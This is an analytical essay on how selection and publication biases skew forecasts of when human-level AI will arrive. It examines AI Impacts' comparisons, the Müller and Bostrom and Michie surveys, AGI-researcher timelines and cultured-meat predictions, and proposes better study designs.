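AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% of voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never", but AI Impacts did not know how many people had voted. When it compared surveys with public statements, it entered the median for this poll as 2056, exactly 50 years after the vote. It appears to have used a lower bound as the median. AI Impacts judged 2056 to be in line with statements by similar people, whose medians ran from 2051 to 2062. The vote can show only that the group's median was later than 2056, possibly much later.

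Other surveys have left their most doubtful respondents out of their results. In a 2011 conference survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, five of the 35 respondents leaned towards "never", and the reported median of 2050 comes from the other 30. Counting the five as later than everyone else would make the median the 18th-earliest date, instead of the midpoint between the 15th and 16th. With so few respondents, this could move the median by a year or by several decades. Müller and Bostrom also excluded "never" answers from their own averages.

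Open-ended answers can also turn out to be correct. In the 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, the most common answer was "more than 50 years", and Muehlhauser noted in 2013 that those respondents would be right if AI had not arrived by 2023. A list of dated predictions from the 1970s would omit their answers because they gave no specific year.

### Predictions about cultured meat

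If people who expect a technology to arrive late tend to stay silent, the same pattern should appear in forecasts of other technologies. Dullaghan (2021), in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, collected 273 public predictions about meat grown from animal cells. Reporters at *Mother Jones* had compiled 186 of them, mostly from companies that make the product. By September 2021, 84 predictions had reached their deadlines, and Dullaghan judged nine right and 75 wrong. After another round of judging in January 2022, the totals were 10 right and 80 wrong. All the wrong predictions were too optimistic.

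Sandberg, who had co-run the 2011 survey, suspected a "publication bias" in technology predictions, in which pessimists don't make any. He suggested that they may think the technology impossible or irrelevant and so ignore requests for a forecast, or that they may find their long timescales too uncertain to state. If people who think a technology impossible ignore requests, surveys will miss some of them too.

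Much of the lopsided score follows from the way people phrase predictions, so it supports Sandberg less strongly than it seems to. A prediction like "on the market within five years" can fail only by being too early. To be wrong by being too late, someone has to say that a thing will *not* happen by a certain date, or name a year and see it happen sooner. Three of the nine correct predictions were denials, such as a scientist's remark in 2017 that he was "at least three years" from selling a product. Dullaghan accepted them on a literal reading, but noted that the speakers may have meant that a product would follow soon after.

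The date on which predictions are graded also affects which errors are found. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion, which happened in 1997. According to the figures in Muehlhauser's article, 13 guessed a year from 1992 to 1995, one guessed 1997, 28 guessed later years and one said "never". Someone grading these answers at the end of 1996 would have found 13 wrong, all too early, and a year later would have found another 29 that were too late. When Dullaghan wrote, cultured meat had gone on sale in one restaurant in Singapore, but 113 predictions about its arrival on the market were still open, most of them about particular companies or meats other than chicken.

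Silence among pessimists also cannot explain why the people who did speak were wrong so often, because it affects which forecasts get into the collection but not whether each one is true. Dullaghan's readers offered other explanations. A former cultured-meat scientist thought the technical problems were much harder than most people knew or cared to admit. Others suggested wishful thinking by people who hate factory farming, or companies' need to create excitement to raise money. One blamed the pandemic, though that can't account for products promised for 2019. The fundraising explanation implies that companies exaggerated, or at least chose the most optimistic date they could defend, and a collection made up mostly of company announcements will contain many such forecasts.

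Dullaghan warned that the collection was probably unrepresentative and did not come from a systematic search. To test Sandberg's suggestion, someone would have had to ask a broad group of food scientists for their dates in, say, 2015 and compare the answers with that year's public predictions. The closest thing to such a test is a later panel exercise, Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, whose forecasts were far more pessimistic than the companies'. But it asked about large-scale production, not first sales, and Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, considered its pessimistic framing misleading. Cultured meat makes Sandberg's explanation plausible but does not show how much of the record it explains.

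### Recording predictions fairly

AI Impacts advised anyone collecting predictions not to record opinions that AI will come before a date while ignoring opinions that it will come after. Following that advice takes more than one column of years. A compiler can give each statement a lower limit, an upper limit or both:

| Statement | AI comes after | AI comes by |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2002: a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 | no limit | 2029 |
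| Kapor, 2002: no machine will have passed by 2029 | 2029 | no limit |
| A reply in the "70 years" group: within 70 years | no limit | 70 years from the reply |
| An AI@50 voter, 2006: 26 to 50 years | 2031 | 2056 |
| An AI@50 voter, 2006: more than 50 years | 2056 | no limit |
| An AI@50 voter, 2006: never | never | never |

Some further rules follow from the errors above:

- Choose the people, books or interviews before looking at what they contain, and note the ones that make no prediction. This is the only protection against losing people who never bring the subject up.
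- Record both sides of a bet and every answer to a poll, including the number of people who gave it.
- Keep the original wording, along with the question and the choices on offer, so that others can see whether the year came from the speaker.
- Never enter a limit as if it were a date. If more than half the group gave only a lower limit, report the share who expect AI by that year and say that the median is later.
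- Give "never" its own mark, and publish results with and without those answers. For a median, "never" can simply count as later than every date, but no average can include it.
- Write any condition beside the number. A date that someone gives on the assumption that AI arrives before 2100, for instance, leaves out whatever chance they give to its arriving later or not at all.

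## Optimists who become experts

Even if a compiler followed all these rules and every AI researcher answered a survey, the predictions might still be too early, because people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers. This is expert selection, the last of AI Impacts' five mechanisms. It happens before anyone decides whether to speak, so it affects anonymous survey answers as much as books and interviews.

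Suppose that 1,000 graduates could go into AI, and that after training half of them would expect human-level AI in 20 years and half in 60. Their median would be 40 years. But AI appeals more to people inclined to expect it early, so 40 people from the early half enter the field and only 10 from the late half. A survey of all 50 gives a median of 20 years. A list of their public statements gives the same median if people with early and late dates are equally likely to speak. Both are 20 years earlier than the median would have been if all 1,000 had trained and been surveyed.

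In the earlier notation, f(t) is the share of the field that expects AI in t years. Let h(t) be the share of a wider population who would expect it then if they knew the subject well, and e(t) the chance that such a person enters the field. Then

f(t) = e(t) h(t) / E[e]

and the public record is proportional to w(t) e(t) h(t). Dividing the record by the survey leaves only w(t), because both contain e(t). The comparison that measures how selectively people speak therefore cannot reveal how selectively they became experts.

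The selection of optimists into AI research is a bias only when someone uses researchers' predictions as evidence of when AI will arrive. A survey of what researchers believe doesn't need to correct for it.

### The argument from group differences

AI Impacts modelled a person's timeline as depending on both their knowledge of AI and other factors, such as general optimism and an understanding of technological history. Training adds knowledge but may not change optimism. If optimists are more likely to become experts, experts would then give earlier dates than random people with the same knowledge. AI Impacts limited the argument to predictions based on personal judgement, because others can check an explicit procedure for this bias. However, it thought that AI predictions relied heavily on judgement.

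The same process could happen again inside the field. Most AI researchers in the 2000s worked on specific tasks, and a minority tried to build AGI directly. Someone who thought AGI was a century away had little reason to join that minority.

AI Impacts sorted the people in its revised MIRI dataset into four groups. These are the numbers of statements made since 2000, with the median year by which each group thought human-level AI more likely than not, as given in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*:

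| Group | Statements | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

AGI researchers' predictions were 18 years earlier than those of other AI researchers, and they made almost a third of the statements. Similarly, 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half targeted AGI researchers in particular.

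The data are rough. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) says a colleague at AI Impacts sorted people quickly, using his knowledge of the field and some web searches, and probably already knew some of the dates they had predicted. AI Impacts also hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier than the others. That matters because people in the dataset tended to predict AI a similar number of years ahead, whenever they spoke. If the AGI researchers' predictions were five years older on average, timing alone would explain about five of the 18 years.

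### From an upper limit to "decades"

AI Impacts treated the gaps between groups' predictions as a probable upper limit on the effect of expert selection. AGI researchers might give earlier dates than their colleagues because of selection, wishful thinking, the planning fallacy (underestimating how long one's own projects will take) or other causes. If all of these push toward earlier dates, selection can account for at most the whole gap. That limit is roughly two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers, and several more decades for AI researchers compared with everyone else.

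Part of each gap arises because a group that loses its optimists becomes too pessimistic. AI Impacts thought this part was small because the remaining group is much larger. For example, if a tenth of AI researchers worked on AGI and their average predicted date was 18 years earlier than their colleagues', it would be about 16 years earlier than the average for all AI researchers, while their colleagues' average would be about two years later.

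The gap is an upper limit on the selection effect only if nothing else makes experts' predictions later. AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could do this. Working on AGI may teach people how hard it is, in which case a selection effect of 30 years could leave a visible gap of only 18. Even if the limit holds, the selection effect could be smaller than the gap. AI Impacts' conclusion that predictions are probably too early "by roughly decades" follows only if selection explains most of the gaps.

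The case is weakest for AI researchers as a whole, who answer the largest surveys. The 50-year gap between them and "others" depends on six people. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, found the opposite gap among far more respondents. He asked when a computer would match or beat a typical person in most professions. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among 200 authors from AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics experts, but 2039 among 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI.

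Walsh's result doesn't rule out expert selection. His readers chose to read about AI and answer a survey, so they were probably more interested in it than most people. More importantly, the selection argument compares experts with ordinary people who have become well informed, and nobody has surveyed that group. If learning about AI leads most people to predict later dates, experts could predict later dates than the public does now, but earlier dates than the public would with the same training. Still, Walsh's survey does remove the simplest evidence for a field-wide bias of decades.

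### Whether specialists know more

Grace considered whether AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner because it really was near and they could see this before other researchers could. In that case their predictions deserve more weight than other people's, whereas selection would be a reason to discount them. She thought some selection was almost certain, but that there were perhaps too many plausible explanations to say how much it contributed.

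She also compared the distributions of the groups' predictions to see which explanation fitted best. About 85% of the AGI researchers predicted earlier dates than the median AI researcher. The planning fallacy might shorten everyone's predicted wait by the same factor, selection would give more weight to the early part of the AI researchers' range, and expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. All three explanations fitted the data roughly equally well.

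In the lognormal model from earlier, if the chance of going into AGI research is proportional to t^(−k), selection divides every date by the same number, just as the planning fallacy might. With s = 0.8, a k of about 1.1 halves every date. A researcher who expects AI in 40 years is then slightly less than half as likely to specialise in AGI as one who expects it in 20, which is not an extreme preference. About 81% of AGI researchers would then expect AI earlier than the median AI researcher does, close to what Grace found.

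Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found a gap of about this size in a separate sample. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at two mainstream AI conferences and at a joint conference on human-level AI that included the annual AGI meeting. They received 164 complete responses. After adjusting for occupation, region and gender, they found that attendees at the human-level AI conference expected machines to master 90% or 99% of paid human tasks in roughly half the time that attendees at the mainstream conferences did.

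Gruetzemacher and colleagues also reported that this group was less uncertain, but that may not reflect better knowledge. They measured uncertainty as the number of years between a person's 10% and 90% dates, and that number halves if every date is half as far away. For most of the scenarios, the range shrank in nearly the same proportion as the median, so the specialists were hardly more certain relative to how soon they expected AI.

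Timelines can also differ widely between groups with the same specialism and no obvious difference in expertise. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with degrees from North America, a difference about as large as the one between the conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on AI Impacts' 2016 survey, describes the difference between its median and Walsh's as tiny compared with the regional difference. Nobody has shown whether culture, education or selection causes the regional difference.

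Following people over time would give better evidence. Researchers could ask students when they expect AGI before they specialise, and again ten years later. If selection were at work, future AGI researchers would already differ from their classmates in the first survey. A gap caused by specialist knowledge would open later, and so, probably, would one caused by the planning fallacy, so the study could distinguish selection from these two explanations but could not tell which of the two caused a later gap.

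People who enter the field for reasons unrelated to their views on AI timelines would provide another test. Suppose a company closes its advertising group and moves the engineers to an AGI project. If the engineers come to expect AI as early as colleagues who volunteered for the project, selection cannot be the main reason for the volunteers' early predictions.

If AGI researchers had early access to good evidence, other researchers should have moved towards their dates once they saw it, because knowledge can spread in a way that temperament mostly can't. Something like this has happened. According to Portfolio, the median in AI Impacts' surveys was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, and a 2025 panel found little difference between expert groups. However, the biggest move came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and its successors gave everyone new evidence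 at once. AGI researchers may have foreseen that progress, or they may have been optimists who happened to be right about it. A track record of predicting AGI itself would be the most direct way to tell, but Sarma and colleagues, who repeat the warning that surveys may over-represent optimists, point out that experts have none.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 shows how much a single group of specialists can move a combined result. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the same standard, which Walsh later took from them. They invited four groups: attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of claims that progress would be easy; participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford;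 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence; and 100 of the most cited living authors in AI.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
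| **All** | **170 of 549** | **31%** | **2022** | **2040** | **2075** |

The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. At the overall response rate of 31%, it would have supplied about 34 answers instead of 72. Walsh thought AGI researchers were predisposed to predict early dates and noted that they were the keenest to reply. The way the survey was sent out also favored them. Müller and Bostrom announced it at the AGI meeting and sent it about ten days later. The philosophy group received it more than a year after its conference, and the Greek researchers received only a message to their mailing list.

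Without the AGI group, the median for a 50% chance would have been about 2048 to 2050. Including its 72 answers lowered the median to 2040, the same as the group's own. This is a larger shift than the weighted average of the four medians, 2045, would suggest, probably because people favour round years. When many answers fall on 2040 and 2050, a modest change in who responds can move the median from one to the other. Müller and Bostrom described researchers who pursue AGI directly as a small minority, so a sample in proportion to the field would probably have given a median close to 2050.

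Müller and Bostrom's own table gives 2050 for the most cited authors, but AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2040, the same year as for the AGI group. The 2040 figure is probably a copying error, because AI Impacts' dates for the most cited authors are identical to its dates for the whole sample.

Müller and Bostrom left out answers of "never", which two people gave for a 10% chance, seven for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the 50% median only three or four places along the ordered list of answers, but it would move the 90% median 14 places. The 2075 date for a 90% chance is therefore less secure than the 2040 date for a 50% chance.

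Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought such AI was unlikely, or thought the idea was confused, would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether other non-respondents felt the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy group and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to respond.

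Three of the 28 answered. The two highly cited authors gave earlier dates than their group's median and mean, and the one person from the philosophy conference gave a date later than the median but earlier than the mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but said the sample was too small to be confident. The other 25 did not answer even when pressed, and they may have been the ones who agreed most with Dreyfus.

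A higher response rate would still not have measured expert selection, because everyone on the list had already joined the field or taken an interest in it. The same is true of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of invited researchers responded at similar rates. That is good evidence about who answers surveys, but it cannot show who becomes a researcher.

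In March 2016, according to Walsh, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked a different group, 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, when AI would be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None of the 80 who replied chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25, and 25% chose "never". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) answered that this was consistent with Bostrom's earlier survey, where most people put a 50% chance of merely human-level AI more than 25 years away. They were right that Etzioni's categories were too broad to show a disagreement. They also quoted Bostrom's view that the medians in his survey gave too little weight to late dates.

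### AI safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone adopted it. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045.

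A reader objected that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to see AI safety as urgent, and so less likely to become leaders in it. Those who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend an AI safety summit. This selection effect is even stronger than the one among AI experts in general. A person can spend a career on computer vision without caring when AGI arrives, but would find it hard to leave another career to prevent a disaster they expect in 2120.

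The narrow range of the summit attendees' answers fits this explanation. One reader of a graph from AI Impacts' 2023 survey estimated that the middle half of researchers' dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. Others in the discussion disagreed about why the surveys differed. One thought it was mostly because they covered different people, while another suggested that automating 90% of jobs is a more practical target than automating all jobs. Both probably contribute. The summit's attendees also read and argue with one another, which would bring their dates closer together even if they had entered the field with very different ones.

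The organisers also selected participants by invitation. A critic complained that they had chosen people partly because they shared a set of ideas that he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and threats to humanity's survival. An organiser agreed that the group leaned that way but thought this was fair for an event about such threats.

An interested audience can differ widely from AI researchers, though the evidence for this is clearer for risk than for dates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Some of that difference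 comes from the wording and the two years between the surveys, and the audience were not safety leaders.

The safety leaders may still be right about 2033. They have spent more time on the question than most AI researchers, and their agreement would be impressive if they had started from different views. Someone could ask them what date they expected before they took up AI safety, and preferably check the answers against what they wrote at the time. If most expected AGI late and changed their minds while studying it, selection would explain less of their agreement than the objection implies.

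## The first estimates of the bias, from past statements and surveys

Comparing survey answers with public statements should detect the mechanisms that affect who speaks and whose predictions get recorded, but not expert selection, which affects both surveys and statements. AI Impacts made such a comparison in 2015. If, for example, AI researchers who answer a survey give a median date of 2050, and similar researchers who volunteer predictions at about the same time give 2040, publication bias may have made the public record ten years too early.

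The ten-year difference between public statements and survey answers measures publication bias only if surveys avoid most of the selection, the two groups of people are similar, and nothing else makes people give different dates in the two settings. AI Impacts argued for the first condition, roughly matched the groups, and assumed the third.

### Why surveys should be less affected

The strongest of AI Impacts' six reasons for expecting less bias in surveys is that respondents answer by default. Someone who expects AI in 2060 or 2080, and would never write an article about it, only has to fill in a box. In a 1972 poll, 63 of 67 computer scientists gave a timeline.

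Surveys also show reverse predictions, because anyone with the full results can count the people who chose "never" or "more than 50 years". This is a good safeguard if analysts use those answers. AI Impacts failed to do so when it entered 2056, a lower limit, as the median for the AI@50 poll.

People usually agree to take part before they see the timeline question. This is a good reason to trust a long questionnaire on many subjects, but a weaker reason to trust a survey at an AGI conference, where everyone can guess what the questions will be about. Respondents may also react to who is asking. Müller and Bostrom sent their survey under their own names, and people from conferences they had organised replied far more often than people who mostly did not know them.

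Surveys take little effort to answer, which gives them a large advantage over books but only a small one over interview remarks or online posts. Quick answers may also be careless, which makes them less reliable but not necessarily earlier or later.

The other two reasons, anonymity and higher participation, are sound in general but did not clearly apply to the surveys AI Impacts had. Attendees of a 2009 AGI conference answered a questionnaire that was not anonymous, and the blogger Alexander Kruel published his interviews with researchers under their names. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists a response rate, 41%, for only one of the six surveys in the comparison.

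### Seven comparisons

AI Impacts matched each survey with people in the MIRI dataset who seemed to resemble the respondents. It split Kruel's interviews into two groups, so there were seven comparisons in all.

| Survey | Who answered | Matching statements | Statement median | Survey median | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | AI researchers | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
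| Kruel, 2011–2012 | AGI researchers | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on AGI's impacts | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people, apparently acquaintances of an AGI enthusiast | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
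| AI@50, 2006 | 123 voters at the Dartmouth anniversary | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on new technologies | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

When a survey covered two kinds of people, AI Impacts gave both medians as a range and did not calculate a gap. It described the predictions in surveys as roughly 0 to 2 decades later than those in the statements. It called the comparison non-rigorous and did not try to control for most variables.

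AI Impacts' summaries of the result differ. On its page about the comparison, it wrote that survey medians are "roughly a decade later", but on its page about publication bias, it put the difference at less than a decade. Both could be true if something other than publication bias caused part of the gap, but AI Impacts knew of no other cause. It also wrote on the comparison page that surveys are rarely more than a decade later than similar statements, although two of the four gaps it gave numbers for are longer than a decade.

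Those four gaps average almost ten years, but that excludes the three surveys that fell within their ranges. Using the midpoint of each range in place of the missing statement median gives those surveys gaps of +2.5, +4 and −0.5 years. The average of all seven gaps is then about six years, and the median is four. Midpoints are crude because nobody knows how many people of each kind answered. The ranges are also so wide, up to 32 years, that a survey could be considerably later than a well-matched set of statements and still fall inside.

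A more serious problem is that AI Impacts gives two different medians for statements by "others". The comparison uses 2062, but the table of group medians on the same page gives 2101 for the six statements that "others" have made since 2000. AI Impacts does not explain the difference, though it says that it kept changing the dataset. If 2101 is right, the Bainbridge respondents gave a date 16 years *earlier* than the matching statements, not 23 years later. Three other comparisons use the same group, and replacing 2062 with 2101 in all four changes the median gap across the seven comparisons to about −15 years. The apparent direction of the bias therefore depends on which median is right for these six statements.

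The three comparisons that leave out "others" gave gaps of +11, −2 and +7 years. Two of these use Kruel's interviews as the survey, but AI Impacts also counted the interviews as statements, so they largely compare his interviewees with themselves. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that 23 of the dataset's 65 predictions came from Kruel's interviews. Only 41 statements made since 2000 went into the group medians, so his interviewees probably account for about half of those.

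This overlap would also hide part of a real bias, because Kruel approached his interviewees and asked them for dates, as a survey does. In the lognormal field described earlier, the public record was 8.2 years too early. If half of the "statements" were answers from an unselected group, the measured gap would fall to 4.4 years.

The cleanest of the seven comparisons is therefore AGI-09, with a gap of seven years, 21 respondents and 13 matching statements.

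Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 was not part of the comparison, but its answers can be compared with the statements in the same way. Its AGI group gave a median of 2040, again seven years later than the median of AGI researchers' statements. Its two groups of AI researchers, the Greek association and the most cited authors, both gave a median of 2050, a year earlier than the 2051 median of AI researchers' statements. On these figures, the gap exists among people who work on AGI but not among AI researchers in general. This could be because AGI researchers have more to gain from a bold prediction, but with so few statements it could equally be chance.

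### Michie's poll

Armstrong and Sotala had already looked for the same difference. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, which Armstrong posted on Sotala's behalf in February 2013, compared the original MIRI data with the earliest known survey, the 1972 poll of computer scientists.

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported that poll in the journal *Nature*. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, thought that there was no objective basis for predicting progress in the field, so that one could only collect opinions. He described the respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field", and gave almost no other details. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is not even clear that he ran the poll himself. His chart shows when they expected a computing system with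 "intelligence at adult human level":

| Years until human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

These are Sotala's counts. Müller and Bostrom report nearly the same numbers but label them percentages. Theirs add up to 62, so they are probably counts too.

Sotala found the respondents much more pessimistic than the people in the database. The difference might have come from the poll's few, widely spaced options, so he assigned each public prediction to the nearest one. A prediction of 15 to 35 years counted as 20, for example, and one of 35 to 50 years counted as 50. A clear difference remained, which he called a single data point giving some support to the idea that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than those who volunteer predictions.

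Sotala's regrouping may have created some of the difference. Muehlhauser reads the 50-year answers as meaning 20 to 50 years. If he is right, a respondent who expected AI in 30 years would have chosen 50, while Sotala's rule would put a public prediction of 30 years in the 20-year group. This could affect many of the statements, because the median prediction in AI Impacts' revised dataset was 30 years away. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, similarly suspected that some respondents had rounded 35 years up to 50.

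Sotala's surveys and database also covered different kinds of people. He left out surveys from AGI conferences because attendees were "extremely self-selected", but the database included AGI researchers and futurists. When Armstrong later divided the statements by group, 54% of those from AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. A database with many AGI researchers would look more optimistic than a poll of computer scientists even if everyone in both fields spoke publicly. AI Impacts avoided this problem by comparing statements by AGI researchers with surveys of AGI researchers, so it could use the surveys that Sotala excluded.

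The post started from Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, but that finding rested on a misread spreadsheet. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained that the column they used to separate 62 experts from 33 non-experts actually recorded whether a *prediction* relied on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. The mistake does not affect the counts from Michie's poll, but the repeated entries in the database gave extra weight to people who often make predictions.

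### Predictions from the same period

AI Impacts rejected Sotala's inference for a different reason. Most of the statements came from recent decades, while all the survey answers came from the early 1970s. AI Impacts thought these circumstances were too different for the comparison to show much about how surveys and statements differ in general. It added that comparing surveys and statements from the same period would probably have shown a larger gap, though that comparison would have rested on very few statements.

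The revised dataset has six statements from before 1980, and all six put AI less than 30 years away. If early predictions came from the same distribution as the rest, each would have an even chance of falling below the dataset's 30-year median, and the chance that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The median answer in Michie's poll was the 50-year option. If the estimates of the 20 people who chose it were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the poll's median was about 42 years, at least 12 years later than the median of the six statements.

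These predictions still are not quite from the same period. Many of the best-known early statements date from around 1960, before the field's first major disappointments, while the poll took place in 1972. Opinions changed considerably in between. In 1962, I. J. Good guessed 1978, which was 16 years away. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away. His date had moved 16 years later in eight years, though he was just as willing to make predictions. A fair test would need statements from about 1970 to 1974 by people like Michie's respondents, and the dataset has hardly any.

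### What else could separate surveys from statements

AI Impacts treated the whole gap as publication bias, but exaggeration like Ben's and several features of the data could also have affected it:

| Feature of the data | Likely effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| Some speakers may give earlier dates than they believe | Larger |
| Some statements are years older than the survey | Larger |
| Kruel's interviews count as statements and as a survey | Smaller |
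| A statement that AI will exist "by 2060" counts as 2060, even if the speaker expects it in 2020 | Smaller |
| The 2056 median for AI@50 is only a lower limit | Smaller |
| People define human-level AI differently | Either |
| A single predicted year may not be a 50% date | Either |
| The groups match only loosely | Either |
| The samples are tiny | Either |

The age of the statements matters because AI Impacts compared predicted calendar years. Someone who said "in 30 years" in 2002 appears ten years earlier than someone who said the same in a 2012 survey. The effect reverses for the Bainbridge survey, which took place in 2005, before many of the statements. Comparing the number of years ahead instead would largely remove this problem.

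Even the cleanest result could change with the choice of milestone. The 2009 conference survey asked about several milestones, and AI Impacts used the date for passing the Turing test, 2040. According to Müller and Bostrom, the same respondents gave 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Compared with the 2033 median of AGI researchers' statements, the survey date is 3 years earlier for the school exam, 7 years later for the Turing test and 12 years later for the Nobel-level research. Other surveys asked about machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" or about AI as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Kruel also told his interviewees to assume favourable political and economic conditions and no global catastrophe, which should have made their dates earlier.

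The difference between a single year and a 50% date could be larger still. Suppose a person's uncertainty follows a lognormal curve with a median of 30 years and s = 0.8. The most likely time for AI to arrive is then about 16 years away. If that person gives the most likely year in an interview and the 50% year in a survey, the survey answer will be about 14 years later. That gap is larger than the whole bias AI Impacts estimated, even though the person neither stayed silent nor exaggerated. Nobody knows how many speakers meant their most likely year. Three of the six surveys (Bainbridge, Klein and AI@50) also asked for a predicted date without mentioning probabilities, so their answers may have the same ambiguity.

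The loosely matched groups include the Bainbridge respondents, who wrote for reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Few of them worked on AI, and they included an official from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and someone from HP's laboratories. The "others" in the MIRI dataset are the people who did not fit any other category. Even with good labels, the people in the dataset could differ from typical members of their field because of where the compilers looked. Muehlhauser attributed 18 of the 65 predictions to a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s. The compilers worked for MIRI, which a member of that group had co-founded, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a site that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser thought that compilers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different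 predictions. If so, the recorded dates would be early because of whom the compilers knew, not because early dates are more likely to be published.

Finally, the medians of such small groups vary a lot by chance. The AGI-09 comparison had groups of 13 and 21 people. If both groups' timelines were drawn from the same lognormal distribution with a median of 30 years, their medians would differ by ten years or more about a third of the time. Chance alone could therefore easily produce a seven-year gap.

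### How much the comparison supports

The evidence weakly suggests that survey answers are later than public statements. Three of the four numerical gaps show later survey dates, but if either direction were equally likely, at least three of four would do so 31% of the time. Michie's poll and Müller and Bostrom's AGI group also point towards later survey answers, while Müller and Bostrom's AI researchers show no gap. The general arguments about who speaks publicly are a better reason to expect early public statements than these numbers.

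The size of the bias is much less certain. The data fit a bias of a few years, but they also fit no bias or a bias of 15 years, because one doubtful median or a change of milestone can move the result that far. "Less than a decade" is a reasonable guess for public statements from roughly 2000 to 2012, but the bias could be larger, because some of the faults, particularly the double use of Kruel's interviews, would have hidden part of it.

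### Asking the same people twice

A better test would compare anonymous and public answers from the same people. Researchers could privately ask everyone who published at a set of conferences for the year by which they think a precisely defined level of AI is 50% likely. They would then search for public predictions the same people made in the past year, and ask anyone who made one what kind of AI and what probability they meant.

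This would give three medians instead of two: what the whole group believes, what the speakers believe and what the speakers say. In the five-person example, it would separate the ten years of publication bias from the three years of exaggeration, while AI Impacts' method would give only the total, 13 years.

Linking private answers to public statements makes it harder to keep respondents anonymous. An independent body could hold the key that links the two and release only group results, or respondents could report their own most recent public predictions. Self-reports would protect anonymity better but be less accurate, since people may remember their old predictions as closer to their current views than they were.

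The study would also have to be large. If 1,000 people answered and 100 of them had spoken publicly, the speakers' median would typically be off by about three years in a field with a 30-year median. The study could then detect a bias of eight years, but not one of three. To get enough speakers, the researchers could invite extra people known to have made predictions, provided each counted for less when calculating the median for the whole field.

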